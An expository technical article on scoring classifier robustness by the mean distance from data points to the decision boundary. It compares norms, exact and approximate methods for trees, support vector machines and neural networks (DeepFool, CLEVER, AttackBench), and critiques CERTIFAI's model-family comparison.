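# Measuring a classifier's robustness by the distance from data points to its decision boundary

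## What the score measures

A classifier is a rule that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might use a patient's test results to label the patient "at risk" or "not at risk", or assign a photograph to one of a thousand kinds of object. People usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of inputs it labels correctly. Robustness is a separate property, which concerns how much an input can change before the prediction changes too. It became a busy research topic after *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) showed that changes a person can hardly see can flip an image classifier's prediction. One way to measure robustness is to find the smallest change that flips the prediction for each data point, then average the sizes of those changes.

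Two features are enough to draw the idea. Plot each patient as a point on a sheet of paper, with blood glucose running across and body mass index running up. The classifier divides the sheet into regions, one colour for each class, and the line where the colours meet is its decision boundary. A patient far inside a region keeps the same prediction through quite large changes, while a patient right beside the line loses it after a nudge. The length of the shortest move that takes a point x to the other side is its boundary distance, D(x):

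D(x) = the smallest ‖r‖ for which x + r and x receive different predictions

Here r is the change and ‖r‖ is its size. The definition stays the same regardless of the number of features. With three features the boundary is a surface, and with the 784 pixels of a small digit image nobody can draw it.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) measures robustness as the mean of D(x) over the data. An adversarial perturbation is a change chosen to flip the prediction. D(x) is therefore a worst-case figure, since noise in a random direction usually has to be much larger to flip it. The altered input x + r may not resemble anything in the data.

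The mean boundary distance depends on the data as well as the classifier. *Quantifying Classifier Utility under Local Differential Privacy* (Zheng and Hu, 2025) uses a one-feature classifier that puts inputs from 0.2 to 0.8 in one class and everything else between 0 and 1 in the other. The input 0.5 has a boundary distance of 0.3. This classifier's mean boundary distance is 0.13 if the data are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and 0.25 if they are spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.6.

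*CERTIFAI* (Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh, 2019) used a version of this mean to score three families of classifier. Decision trees, which classify by a series of questions about single features, scored lowest. On a diabetes data set, the tree was also much less accurate than the other classifiers. Sharma and colleagues took this as a sign that such a simple model could not capture how the classes divide, and argued that more points would therefore lie near its boundaries, lowering the score. This explanation is plausible, but the last step needs checking, because a boundary that fits badly can still lie far from nearly all the points.

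### The size of a change

The score means little until someone says how to measure a change. The usual measures are called norms. The L0 norm counts the features that change. L1 adds up the absolute changes, L2 is the ordinary straight-line length, and L∞ is the largest change in any single feature. (L0 is not strictly a norm, though the literature treats it as one.)

The linear classifier f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10, for example, predicts one class where f is positive and the other where f is negative. Its boundary is the line where f equals zero. At the point (4, 2), f is 10, so a change to the point must lower f by 10 to reach the boundary.

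| Norm | Smallest change from (4, 2) | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | change either feature alone | 1 |
| L1 | lower x₂ by 2.5 | 2.5 |
| L2 | lower x₁ by 1.2 and x₂ by 1.6 | 2 |
| L∞ | lower both features by about 1.43 | about 1.43 |

Under L1 the whole change goes into x₂, because each unit of x₂ moves f by 4 and each unit of x₁ moves it by only 3. Under L∞ only the largest change counts, so moving the other feature just as far does not increase the distance. The L2 change is perpendicular to the line. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes this case as an orthogonal projection onto the boundary.

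The last three rows of the table follow from one formula. For a linear classifier f(x) = w·x + b, where w is the list of weights,

D(x) = |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1

where p is the norm that measures the change and q is its so-called dual. L2 is its own dual; L1 and L∞ are duals of each other. For weights 3 and 4, then, the divisor is 5 under L2 (the length of the weight vector), 4 under L1 (the largest weight) and 7 under L∞ (the sum of the weights). The reason is short. To reach the boundary, w·r has to cancel f(x). Hölder's inequality limits |w·r| to ‖w‖_q times ‖r‖_p, so no change smaller than |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q can do it, and a change in the right direction achieves exactly that size. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) states the result for every p from 1 to ∞, and *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) credits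 the underlying projection formula to Melachrinoudis (1997).

The classifier's output has to be divided by the norm of the weights to give a distance, because scaling the weights and bias together changes the output without moving the boundary. For example, 30x₁ + 40x₂ − 100 has the same boundary as f and makes the same predictions, but its output at (4, 2) is 100. Dividing by 50, the norm of its weights, gives the actual distance of 2.

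For a single linear classifier, switching norms multiplies every point's boundary distance by the same constant. But switching norms can change which of two classifiers is more robust at a point. For example, g(x) = 5x₁ − 10 has a vertical boundary, like a decision tree's split on one feature. At (4, 2), g equals 10, as f does, and its boundary distance is 2 under L1, L2 and L∞. The two classifiers tie under L2, but f is more robust at that point under L1 (2.5 against 2), and g is more robust under L∞ (2 against 1.43). In comparisons of trees with smoother models, part of the gap may therefore come from the norm.

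The distance also depends on what values the features can take. If x₂ cannot fall below zero, it cannot be lowered by 2.5, and the smallest L1 change becomes 2 in x₂ plus 0.67 in x₁, or 2.67 in total. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) includes such limits in the definition by requiring the altered input to stay within the permitted range.

The right norm depends on the kind of change one is worried about. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) illustrates with an image network how the smallest change that flips the label is concentrated in a few pixels as p falls towards 1 and spreads over all of them as p grows. Scionis and colleagues point out that a model that withstands the spread-out kind may be much weaker against the concentrated kind. Fawzi and colleagues concluded that no norm is right for every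 case. They thought L∞ suits digit images because the pixels are nearly all black or white and a small change to each cannot turn one digit into another. But they also built a toy set of pale grey pictures (a basketball, a football, an umbrella) in which no pixel differs by as much as 0.11 between any two images, so a change of L∞ size 0.11 can turn one object into another.

### What the mean is easily mistaken for

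A support vector machine is a classifier that places its boundary to leave the widest possible gap to the training points. The width of that gap is called the margin, which is easily confused with the mean boundary distance. Fawzi and colleagues note two differences. First, the margin is traditionally the smallest distance from any training point to the boundary, while their score is the average. If four points lie at distances 0.1, 3, 3 and 3, the smallest is 0.1 and the mean is about 2.3. Second, when a support vector machine uses a kernel to draw curved boundaries, it works in a transformed space, and the margin is a distance in that space. The mean boundary distance is measured in the original input space, where one unit still means one unit of glucose. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) use the word differently in *MMA Training*. They call each point's own input-space distance its margin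 and train networks to increase the average.

A more common measure is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under every change up to a size ε fixed in advance. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) separates such error-rate measures from radius-based ones, which measure the smallest change that alters the classifier's label. RobustBench, a standard public ranking of robust image models, uses robust accuracy at a single ε. Scionis and colleagues criticise the use of a single ε because the order of the models can change with ε.

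Mean distance to the boundary and accuracy under perturbations of size up to ε can rank two classifiers differently. Suppose classifiers A and B each label four data points correctly. A's points lie at distances 0.5, 0.5, 5 and 5 from its boundary, and B's all lie at 1.5, so A has the higher mean, 2.75 against 1.5. With ε set at 1, perturbations can make A mislabel two of its points, but none of B's points can be mislabelled. With ε at 2, A can still mislabel only two, while B can mislabel all four.

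Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) favored the fixed threshold in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*. They report the near-boundary share, which is the fraction of points whose boundary distance is at most ε, and the mean distance among those points only. They consider any distance beyond ε irrelevant. On that view, A should get no extra credit for having two points as far out as 5, although those points make up most of its score in a plain mean. Ding and colleagues had the same problem in training and set a maximum distance beyond which a point brings no further reward.

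### Points the classifier already gets wrong

D(x) compares the prediction at x with the prediction at x + r without using the correct label, so a misclassified point far from the boundary counts as very robust. In the extreme case, a classifier gives every input the same label. No change to an input flips its prediction, so no point has a finite boundary distance, and the classifier counts as perfectly robust even though it is useless. Fawzi and colleagues mention this case in a footnote and exclude trivial classifiers from their theorems. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) defines the measure only for classifiers that are not constant.

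Excluding constant classifiers does not remove the difficulty, because a boundary can also lie far outside the data. If the −10 in f is changed to +990, the boundary still exists, but every patient with positive readings falls on the same side of it, and the distance from (4, 2) rises from 2 to 202.

A common variant uses the correct labels and measures the smallest change that makes the prediction wrong, so a misclassified point has distance zero. *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) assigns zero to a misclassified point, the size of the change if a search finds one that works, and infinity if it finds none. It then reports the median, which stays finite when only a few values are infinite. According to Fawzi and colleagues, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* also used this variant, and their own mean is always at least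 as large as the variant's. Suppose nine points are classified correctly at distance 1 from the boundary and a tenth is misclassified at distance 3. The plain mean is 1.2, and the variant gives 0.9.

The variant penalises errors, but a constant classifier still has no finite distance at the points it happens to label correctly. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, prefer a stricter definition that fixes this. They measure the distance to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong, judged by the true label of the altered input. A constant classifier then has a finite score, because a point can move to where the true label is different, and only a classifier that makes no errors has an infinite score. The three definitions agree when the classifier is right on the original data and small changes don't alter the true label. Otherwise they can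 differ a lot. Diochnos and colleagues analysed rules that output "yes" only if every feature on a list is switched on, with distance counted as the number of features flipped. If a learned rule has 20 features on its list and the true rule has only two of them, the learned rule outputs "no" almost always and is wrong on about a quarter of all inputs. By their formulas, its mean boundary distance is 10 flips, while its mean distance to an error is at most 3.

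However, the stricter definition needs the true label of every altered input, and those labels are available only for synthetic problems. Most measurements therefore use the plain mean or the variant. It helps to check which one was used and to read it alongside the accuracy.

### A common scale

Boundary distances depend on the units of the features. If x₁ in the earlier example is a length in metres, converting it to centimetres reduces its weight from 3 to 0.03 and increases the L2 distance from (4, 2) from 2 to about 2.5, although every prediction stays the same. Likewise, the threshold of 20 that Bastani and colleagues used for image pixels running from 0 to 255 is equivalent to about 0.08 for pixels running from 0 to 1. Distances also depend on the number of features. Under L2, changing each of d features by t gives a total change of t√d, which is 2t with four features and 28t with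 784, so a score of 0.5 on a data set with four features is hardly comparable to 0.5 on one with 784.

Comparing boundary distances across data sets requires a reference length from each one. Fawzi and colleagues used the average distance from a training point to the nearest training point of the other class. For telling handwritten fours from fives, that average was 0.72, and a linear support vector machine had a mean boundary distance of 0.08, about a ninth of it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divided each point's boundary distance by the length of the input vector. Sharma and colleagues divided the mean boundary distance by the expected distance between two points of the same class.

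Dividing by a single number for the whole data set cannot change which of two models ranks higher when both are tested on the same data, because the divisor cancels out. Using a different divisor for each point can change the ranking, since it gives some inputs more weight than others.

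## Computing the distance in trees, support vector machines and neural networks

The formula |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q gives the exact boundary distance for linear classifiers, including linear support vector machines. Other classifiers need an algorithm, which may not find the exact distance. If a search finds a change that flips the prediction, the size of that change is an upper bound on the distance, because the smallest such change can be no larger. A proof that no change below a certain size flips the prediction gives a lower bound. For example, if a search finds a change of size 0.5 that flips the prediction, and a proof rules out every change smaller than 0.3, the exact distance lies between 0.3 and 0.5.

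### A single decision tree

Suppose a decision tree predicts A if x₁ ≤ 5. If not, it predicts A when x₂ ≤ 3 and B otherwise. The point (7, 4) fails both tests, so the tree predicts B. Lowering x₁ by 2 or x₂ by 1 would change the prediction to A. The second change is smaller, so the point's distance to the boundary is 1.

The same reasoning works for a tree of any size, because the inputs that reach a given leaf (an end point of the tree, which holds a prediction) always form a box. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses this fact in an exact algorithm. The algorithm starts at the top of the tree with the whole input space and narrows one feature's range at each test until every leaf has its box. For each leaf with a different label, it then computes how far each of the data point's features must move to enter the box, which is zero for a feature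 already in range. The norm of those moves is the distance to the box, and the smallest such distance is the boundary distance. The running time grows in proportion to the size of the tree.

Chen and colleagues work with L∞, but the same moves give the distance under any norm. From (4, 2), where the example tree predicts A, both features must rise by 1 to enter the B box. The distance is 1 under L∞, 1.41 under L2 and 2 under L1. (Strictly, each feature must rise by slightly more than 1, so these figures are limits.)

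The edge of a box is not always part of the decision boundary. At (5.1, 2), lowering x₁ by 0.1 moves the point into a different leaf, but that leaf also predicts A. The nearest leaf that predicts B is 1 away.

### Tree ensembles

Random forests and boosted trees add up the outputs of many trees and, with two classes, predict the class from the sign of the total. To change the prediction, the input must move into a new combination of leaves, one from each tree, whose boxes all overlap. With 100 trees of 16 leaves each, there are about 10¹²⁰ combinations.

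Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved that computing this distance for tree ensembles is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it for every ensemble in polynomial time unless P = NP. They show that a fast algorithm for this problem would also give a fast way to solve 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or not-b or c", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all. Kantchelian and colleagues build one tree for each clause. The tree outputs 1 if the clause is true, and minus the number of clauses if it is false. With 13 clauses, a choice that satisfies them all gives a total of 13, while any false clause makes the total at most 12 − 13 = −1. An input with a positive total therefore exists only if the 3-SAT problem has a solution. So even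 finding an input at any distance that flips the classification can be hard.

The proof concerns the worst case, and the problem may be easier for ensembles trained on real data. Kantchelian and colleagues write the search for these ensembles as a mixed integer linear program, which standard software can solve. Such a program minimises a weighted sum of unknowns under linear constraints, and some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. The table shows their method applied to the small tree above at the point (7, 4), with an output of 1 for A and −1 for B.

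| Part of the program | In the example |
|---|---|
| A split variable for each test, 1 if the altered input passes and 0 if not | p₁ for x₁ ≤ 5, p₂ for x₂ ≤ 3 |
| A leaf variable for each leaf, 1 if the altered input reaches it | l₁ and l₂ for the A leaves, l₃ for the B leaf |
| Exactly one leaf per tree | l₁ + l₂ + l₃ = 1 |
| The leaf must match the test results | p₁ = l₁ = 1 − (l₂ + l₃), and l₂ ≤ p₂ ≤ 1 − l₃ |
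| The prediction must flip to A | l₁ + l₂ − l₃ ≥ 0 |
| Objective: the size of the change under L1 | minimise 2p₁ + p₂ |

If both split variables are 0, the constraints force l₃ to be 1, and the prediction stays B. Setting p₁ to 1 flips the prediction with an objective value of 2. Setting only p₂ to 1 makes l₂ equal 1 and flips the prediction with an objective value of 1, which is the minimum.

With more trees, each tree gets its own leaf constraints, and the flip constraint adds up the outputs of all the trees. The program also needs constraints between tests on the same feature. An input with x₁ ≤ 5 must also satisfy x₁ ≤ 8, so the first split variable cannot exceed the second. The weights in the objective add up across tests on the same feature. If another tree tests x₁ ≤ 2, moving x₁ from 7 to 2 changes it by 5 in total, so the test at 5 gets a weight of 2 and the test at 2 gets the remaining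 3. For L2 the program adds up squared changes, and for L0 it counts the features that change. For L∞ it adds a variable b that must be at least as large as the change in every feature, and minimises b.

When the solver finishes, the distance it returns is exact apart from a small numerical tolerance. Chen and colleagues found that the method took an average of 0.012 seconds per point for boosted trees on a breast cancer data set and 68 minutes on HIGGS, a much larger one. Kantchelian and colleagues also tried it on an ensemble they had trained to resist small changes, and the solver was still running after a day. For that ensemble, they reported the smallest change found within an hour that flipped the prediction, which gives only an upper bound on the distance.

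### Faster lower bounds for ensembles

Chen and colleagues get a lower bound much faster by checking whether any change of size up to ε can flip the prediction. They first discard every leaf whose box lies more than ε from the data point. If flipping the prediction requires a positive total, they add up the highest remaining leaf output from each tree. If that sum is negative, no change within ε can flip the prediction, so ε is a lower bound on the distance.

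The sum can be too conservative, since it may combine leaves that no single input can reach. Suppose one tree outputs 1 if x₁ ≤ 5 and −2 otherwise, and another outputs 1 if x₁ > 6 and −2 otherwise. At x₁ = 5.5 the total is −4. Each tree's highest-valued leaf is about 0.5 away, and these two leaves sum to 2, so the method cannot rule out a change of class beyond that distance. But no value of x₁ satisfies both x₁ ≤ 5 and x₁ > 6, so the total never rises above −1.

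To tighten the bound, Chen and colleagues merge trees in small groups and keep only combinations of leaves whose boxes overlap. If every pair of boxes in a collection overlaps, all of them share a common point, so checking pairs is enough. Merging the groups again tightens the bound further, and merging all the trees gives the exact answer. To find the largest ε that passes the test, they use a ten-step binary search, which *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) also describes. On HIGGS the whole calculation took 1.3 seconds per point.

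They also ran a search that uses only the model's predictions, which gives an upper bound. These are their average L∞ distances for ordinary boosted trees, over 500 points per data set with features scaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Data set | Lower bound | Exact distance | Prediction-only search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.208 | 0.210 | 0.221 |
| Diabetes | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.064 |
| Handwritten 2 or 6 | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.152 |
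| Webspam | 0.0005 | 0.00076 | 0.027 |

The search overestimated the distance by only 5% on the breast cancer data, but its estimate was about 36 times too high on webspam. The lower bound was within about a third of the true distance on all four datasets. For tree ensembles, a search that uses only predictions can therefore greatly overestimate the distance, even when it always finds a point with a different predicted class.

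### Following the slope

A kernel support vector machine computes a score f(x) from the similarity of an input x to certain training points. With the common RBF kernel, similarity falls smoothly with distance, so the boundary can curve around groups of points. A neural network's output f(x) also usually changes gradually with the input. Both models have a gradient ∇f, which gives the direction and steepness of f's fastest increase, but neither divides the input space into a short list of boxes.

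DeepFool, the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, uses the gradient to treat the model as linear near the current point. On that assumption the boundary lies at a distance of

|f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖

under L2. This is the linear formula with the gradient in place of the weights. DeepFool moves the point by that amount, recalculates the gradient and repeats until the prediction flips. With more than two classes, it compares the predicted class with each rival at every step and heads for the boundary that looks nearest.

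For a linear classifier the first step is exact. For other models it can lead to the wrong part of the boundary. Consider a one-feature model with

f(x) = x − 5·max(0, x − 8)

which a small neural network can compute. The output rises steadily up to x = 8, then falls steeply, and is zero at x = 0 and x = 10. At x = 7 the output is 7 and the slope is 1, so DeepFool moves 7 to the left and reaches the boundary at 0. The nearest boundary is at 10, only 3 away, but the slope at 7 gives no hint of it.

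Any search that relies on local slopes has this weakness, so the distance it finds is an upper bound. Stronger searches reduce the error by using more computation. Carlini and Wagner's method minimises a weighted sum of the size of the change and a penalty for failing to flip the prediction, and repeats the search with different weights. Another method, DDN, searches within a fixed radius, then shrinks the radius if it finds a flip and enlarges it if it does not. Exact methods exist for networks built from max(0, x) units like the one above, but the problem is NP-hard for these networks too. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) considered exact methods practical only for very small networks.

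### A guarantee close to the boundary

Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, prove that a simple gradient search cannot be far off if the point is close enough to the boundary. Their search calculates the gradient once and follows it in a straight line to the first crossing. Call the length of that line t(x). For points within some distance σ of the boundary,

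t(x) / 1.46 ≤ D(x) ≤ t(x)

up to rounding. If the line is 0.30 long, for example, the exact distance is at least 0.205.

The proof uses two facts about smooth functions. Close to the boundary, the gradient at x points in nearly the same direction as the gradient at the nearest boundary point, which is the ideal direction. A small enough piece of the boundary is also nearly flat, so a line in a slightly different direction still meets it soon. The limit on σ depends on how steep f is compared with how quickly its slope changes, and there is no limit for a linear classifier.

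The theorem assumes that f is perfectly smooth, which many networks are not, and that its gradient is never zero on the boundary. Nor can anyone easily calculate σ for a real network. Brau and colleagues estimated it by comparing their straight-line search with a much slower search that they used as a reference:

| Data set | Estimated σ | Mean distance, slow search | Mean distance, DeepFool | Mean distance, straight line |
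|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.59 | 1.33 | 1.71 | 1.65 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 1.09 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.58 | 2.62 | 3.14 | 3.67 |

In every row, the mean distance is more than twice σ, so the guarantee does not cover many of the points in the mean. On CIFAR-10, the straight-line mean is 2.2 times the reference. DeepFool's mean is closer, at about 1.5 times the reference, but the theorem does not cover DeepFool. One image in Fashion-MNIST and one in CIFAR-10 violated the bound even within the estimated σ, so those estimates were slightly too large.

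The result is more useful for estimating the share of points within ε of the boundary than the mean distance. If ε is small enough, that share depends on the points for which a gradient search is most accurate.

### CLEVER, an estimated lower bound

Weng and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the distance with a score called CLEVER. If a model's output is 7 at some point and never changes by more than 4 per unit of distance, moving the point by less than 7/4 = 1.75 cannot bring the output to zero. These figures come from the one-feature model at x = 7, where the exact distance is 3. The lower bound is f(x) / L, where L is the steepest slope (the local Lipschitz constant) within a chosen radius R of the point. The bound cannot exceed R, because L does not account for slopes farther out. With several classes, f is the predicted class's output minus another class's, and the bound is the smallest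 result over all the other classes.

The bound is valid if L is right, but the steepest slope of a large network is hard to find. Weng and colleagues estimate it by drawing 500 batches of 1,024 random points around the input and recording the steepest slope in each batch. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, describes how such maxima are distributed. They fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper limit, to the 500 maxima and use that limit as L.

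On average, the CLEVER scores were below the distances that searches found, as estimates of a lower bound should be. For one MNIST network, the mean score under L2 was 0.72, against 1.50 for Carlini and Wagner's search. But for Inception-v3, a large image network, the score exceeded the size of a change already known to flip the classification for up to 25% of images, depending on the target class, so it is not a true lower bound.

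Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His main example of how the estimate fails is gradient masking, which *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) defines as the case where flips exist but a network's gradients are no use for finding them. Suppose the one-feature model rounds x to a whole number before calculating f. The output then changes in steps, and its slope is zero at almost every point. Random sampling finds no steep slope, so the score rises to its maximum R, even though the prediction still flips near x = 10.

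CLEVER's developers replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that the score uses the network's raw outputs rather than the probabilities computed from them, whose slopes can vanish for numerical reasons. They also argued that sampling many random points around the image is likely to include points outside a small region where gradients are masked. They accepted that layers with no usable gradient, such as one that rounds pixel values, remained a concern, and treated that case separately.

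The reply addresses some kinds of masking but does not refute Goodfellow's general point. A random sample can miss a narrow steep region, and the score is then too high. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) also notes that the method is not sound, meaning that its bounds are not guaranteed.

Later measurements support the objection. *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Siedel, Gupta and Morozov, 2024) compared CLEVER scores with the distances to flips found by searches on 500 CIFAR-10 images. With the original sample sizes, the score exceeded the distance to a known flip, which is impossible for a true lower bound, for 14% to 17% of images under L2 across three networks. Under L∞, the figure was 54% for a network trained on randomly distorted images. That network's mean CLEVER score was 0.0128, above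 the mean upper bound of 0.0102. Siedel and colleagues suspect that training on random distortions caused errors in a method that samples at random, which counts against the developers' hope that random sampling would get around masking. CLEVER is still cited as a way to estimate local slopes, for instance in the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), but its scores should not be treated as proven lower bounds.

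### How close the searches come

For large networks the exact distance is usually unknown, so nobody can measure a search's error directly. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) instead compared searches with each other. They ran 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based searches on image networks, with the same limit on model queries for each. For each image, they took the size of the smallest change that flipped the network's prediction in any of the searches as the best known distance, and compared each search's result with it.

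Their score is 100% for a search that always matches the best known distance, and 0% for one that finds no change of class within the largest of those distances. On CIFAR-10 under L2, the best searches scored 92.9%, while two library versions of DeepFool scored 41% and 32%. Under L∞, the best search scored 97.6% and DeepFool scored 47%. The test was hard for DeepFool because four of the five networks had defences, one of which obscured gradients.

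These percentages can be converted into mean boundary distances. Cinà and colleagues compute them from the area under the curve of robust accuracy against ε, which equals the mean distance found when misclassified images count as zero and large distances are capped at the end of the curve. The score is therefore the share of the possible excess over the best known mean that a search avoids. For example, suppose a model labels every image correctly and its best known distances have a mean of 0.2 and a maximum of 1. A search that scores 92.9%, near the top of the ranking, would give a mean of about 0.26, more than a quarter above the best known mean. One that scores 40% would give about 0.68.

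Results depend on the software as well as the method. Under L1, the original version of the APGD search scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while the version in ART, a popular library, scored about 26%. The ART version restarted from five random points instead of one and used up its queries before trying smaller changes. Siedel and colleagues also found that ART's version of DeepFool gave loose results, and that a simple search did better by taking tiny steps and stopping as soon as the predicted class changed.

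No search scored 100%, so combining several is worthwhile. Each search gives an upper bound on a point's distance to the boundary, and the smallest of these is the best available. Even this minimum may be too high, because all the searches could have missed a closer point where the predicted class changes.

### The effect on comparisons

Any error in a weak search makes the model look more robust than it is. The size of the error varies between models, so it can also change their ranking. Chen and colleagues measured both ordinary boosted trees and boosted trees trained to resist small changes. On webspam, this training raised the exact mean distance about twentyfold, from 0.00076 to 0.015. The prediction-only search gave means of 0.027 and 0.048, a gain of less than twofold. It overstated the distance far more for the ordinary model than for the robustly trained one, which hid most of the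 difference between them.

Comparing distances between model families is also risky, because the best method for one family may not work for another. Kantchelian and colleagues had exact distances for ordinary tree ensembles but only gradient-search results for their neural network and RBF support vector machine, which favours the latter two. Sharma and colleagues avoided this difference in method by using the same genetic search, which needs only predictions, for every model. The errors can still differ, since the same search may come close to the nearest point where the prediction changes in one family and miss it by a wide margin in another.

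A search can overestimate a network's distances but not underestimate them, so it can show that a network is less robust than a tree, but not that it is more robust. Suppose a tree has an exact mean distance of 0.3. If a search gives a network a mean of 0.2, the tree is certainly more robust on those points. If the search gives 0.5, the order is unknown until someone finds closer flips that bring the network's mean below 0.3 or proves a lower bound above 0.3.

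## A comparison of three model families that sees only predictions

CERTIFAI is meant for people who need to examine a classifier but cannot look inside it, such as a regulator checking a lender's model. It sends inputs to the classifier and uses the predictions to search for counterfactuals. Sharma and colleagues use the counterfactuals to explain decisions, check fairness and score robustness. For example, a counterfactual can show a rejected applicant what would have changed the decision. The robustness score is the average distance from data points to their counterfactuals.

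### The genetic search

For an input x, the search looks for the point c that makes d(x, c) as small as possible while f(c) differs from f(x). It starts from a random set of candidates that all receive a different prediction from x. Each candidate has a fitness of 1/d(x, c), so closer candidates are fitter. The search then repeats four steps:

1. Selection keeps the fittest candidates.
2. Mutation changes some feature values at random.
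3. Crossover swaps some feature values between candidates.
4. A filter removes every candidate that now receives the same prediction as x.

After a fixed number of rounds, or generations, the fittest candidate left is the counterfactual.

For example, the small tree from the previous section predicts A if x₁ ≤ 5 or x₂ ≤ 3, and B otherwise. The input (7, 4) is a B, and its exact L1 distance to the boundary is 1. Suppose two of the random candidates are (2, 9) and (8, 1), at distances 10 and 4. Swapping their x₁ values gives (8, 9), which is discarded because it is also a B, and (2, 1), at distance 8. A mutation could then change (8, 1) to (8, 2.8), at distance 2.2, and another could change that to (7.1, 2.8), at distance 1.3. More generations would probably bring the distance closer to 1, but the procedure doesn't show when the distance has reached its minimum.

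Sharma and colleagues acknowledge in the published version that their search may miss the nearest counterfactual, and they say that any practical method for arbitrary black-box models has the same weakness. That is fair, but because of this weakness, every distance in their comparison is an upper bound on the true distance.

The amount of searching also varies. Sharma and colleagues used a mutation probability of 0.2 and a crossover probability of 0.5, and set the number of candidates to the square of the number of features, up to 30,000. That gives only 16 candidates for four features and 64 for eight. But in a separate experiment on diabetes data with eight features, they used 500 candidates and 300 generations, so it is unclear which settings produced the diabetes scores.

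Users can limit the range of a feature or forbid it to change. For one patient, the unrestricted search proposed lowering body mass index from 35.3 to 10.1, which is too low to survive for long. With limits, it proposed lowering glucose from 115 to 71 instead. Such limits can increase the boundary distance, and the paper does not say whether the program applied any when it computed the robustness scores.

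### From distances to CERScore and NCERScore

For numerical features in a table, the distance is an L1 norm with each feature on its own scale:

d(x, c) = the sum over features of |xᵢ − cᵢ| / MADᵢ

MADᵢ is the median absolute deviation of feature i, the median distance of its values from their median. Dividing by MADᵢ keeps features whose values vary widely from dominating the distance. If MADᵢ were 20 for glucose, a fall of 44 would count as 2.2. For categorical features, such as occupation, the distance depends on whether the two values match. The preprint weights the numerical and categorical parts by their shares of the features, while the published version adds them without weights. The difference doesn't affect the comparison of model families, because all three data sets used there have only numerical features.

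CERScore is the mean of these distances over the inputs:

CERScore = E[d(x, c*)]

where c* is the counterfactual the search found for x and E is an average. This is the plain mean, in which misclassified points count like any others.

NCERScore divides CERScore by the expected distance between two points of the same class:

NCERScore = E[d(x, c*)] / Σₖ P(class k) · E[d(xᵢ, xⱼ) for xᵢ and xⱼ in class k]

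The denominator is the average distance within each class, weighted by class size. A score of 0.074, for example, means the average counterfactual was 7.4% as far away as a typical member of the same class.

Sharma and colleagues introduced this division to make models trained on different data sets easier to compare. It removes the units, but the score still depends on how far apart the classes are. Suppose a single feature separates two classes, one spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the other from 2 to 3. With the boundary midway, at 1.5, the mean distance from a point to the boundary is 1. Two points of the same class are 1/3 apart on average, so NCERScore is 3. If the second class runs from 9 to 10 instead and the boundary moves to 5, the score rises to 13.5, although both boundaries are optimally placed. A higher NCERScore on one data set than on another may therefore come from the data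 rather than the model.

CERTIFAI also uses this average distance to measure fairness. Sharma and colleagues average the distance over the people in one group who received an unfavourable prediction and call the result the group's burden. A longer distance improves the robustness score but increases the burden, because people have to change more to get a better decision.

### The scores for trees, support vector machines and neural networks

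Sharma and colleagues trained a decision tree, a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, and a neural network on each of three small, widely used data sets. The Pima data concern diabetes risk in 768 patients, the breast cancer data describe 569 tissue samples, and the Iris data give four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species. The table shows NCERScore, with test accuracy in brackets.

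| Data set | Decision tree | Support vector machine | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pima diabetes | 0.074 (73.25%) | 0.387 (81.42%) | 0.486 (98.61%) |
| Breast cancer | 0.081 (95.80%) | 0.121 (96.50%) | 0.124 (96.50%) |
| Iris | 0.132 (95.67%) | 0.235 (95.67%) | 0.241 (95.67%) |

The tree has the lowest score on every data set, and the neural network has the highest. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the network is the most robust of the three. However, the network leads the support vector machine by less than 3% on the breast cancer and Iris data sets. The table has no confidence intervals, and a random search could easily produce a difference that small.

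The tree trails the network by much more. The network's score is 6.6 times the tree's on Pima, 1.8 times on Iris and 1.5 times on breast cancer. These are ratios of upper bounds, so they do not prove that the network is more robust. To reverse the order on Pima, the search would have to overestimate the network's distances by a factor of more than six, which seems unlikely with only eight features. An overestimate by a factor of 1.5 on breast cancer is more plausible.

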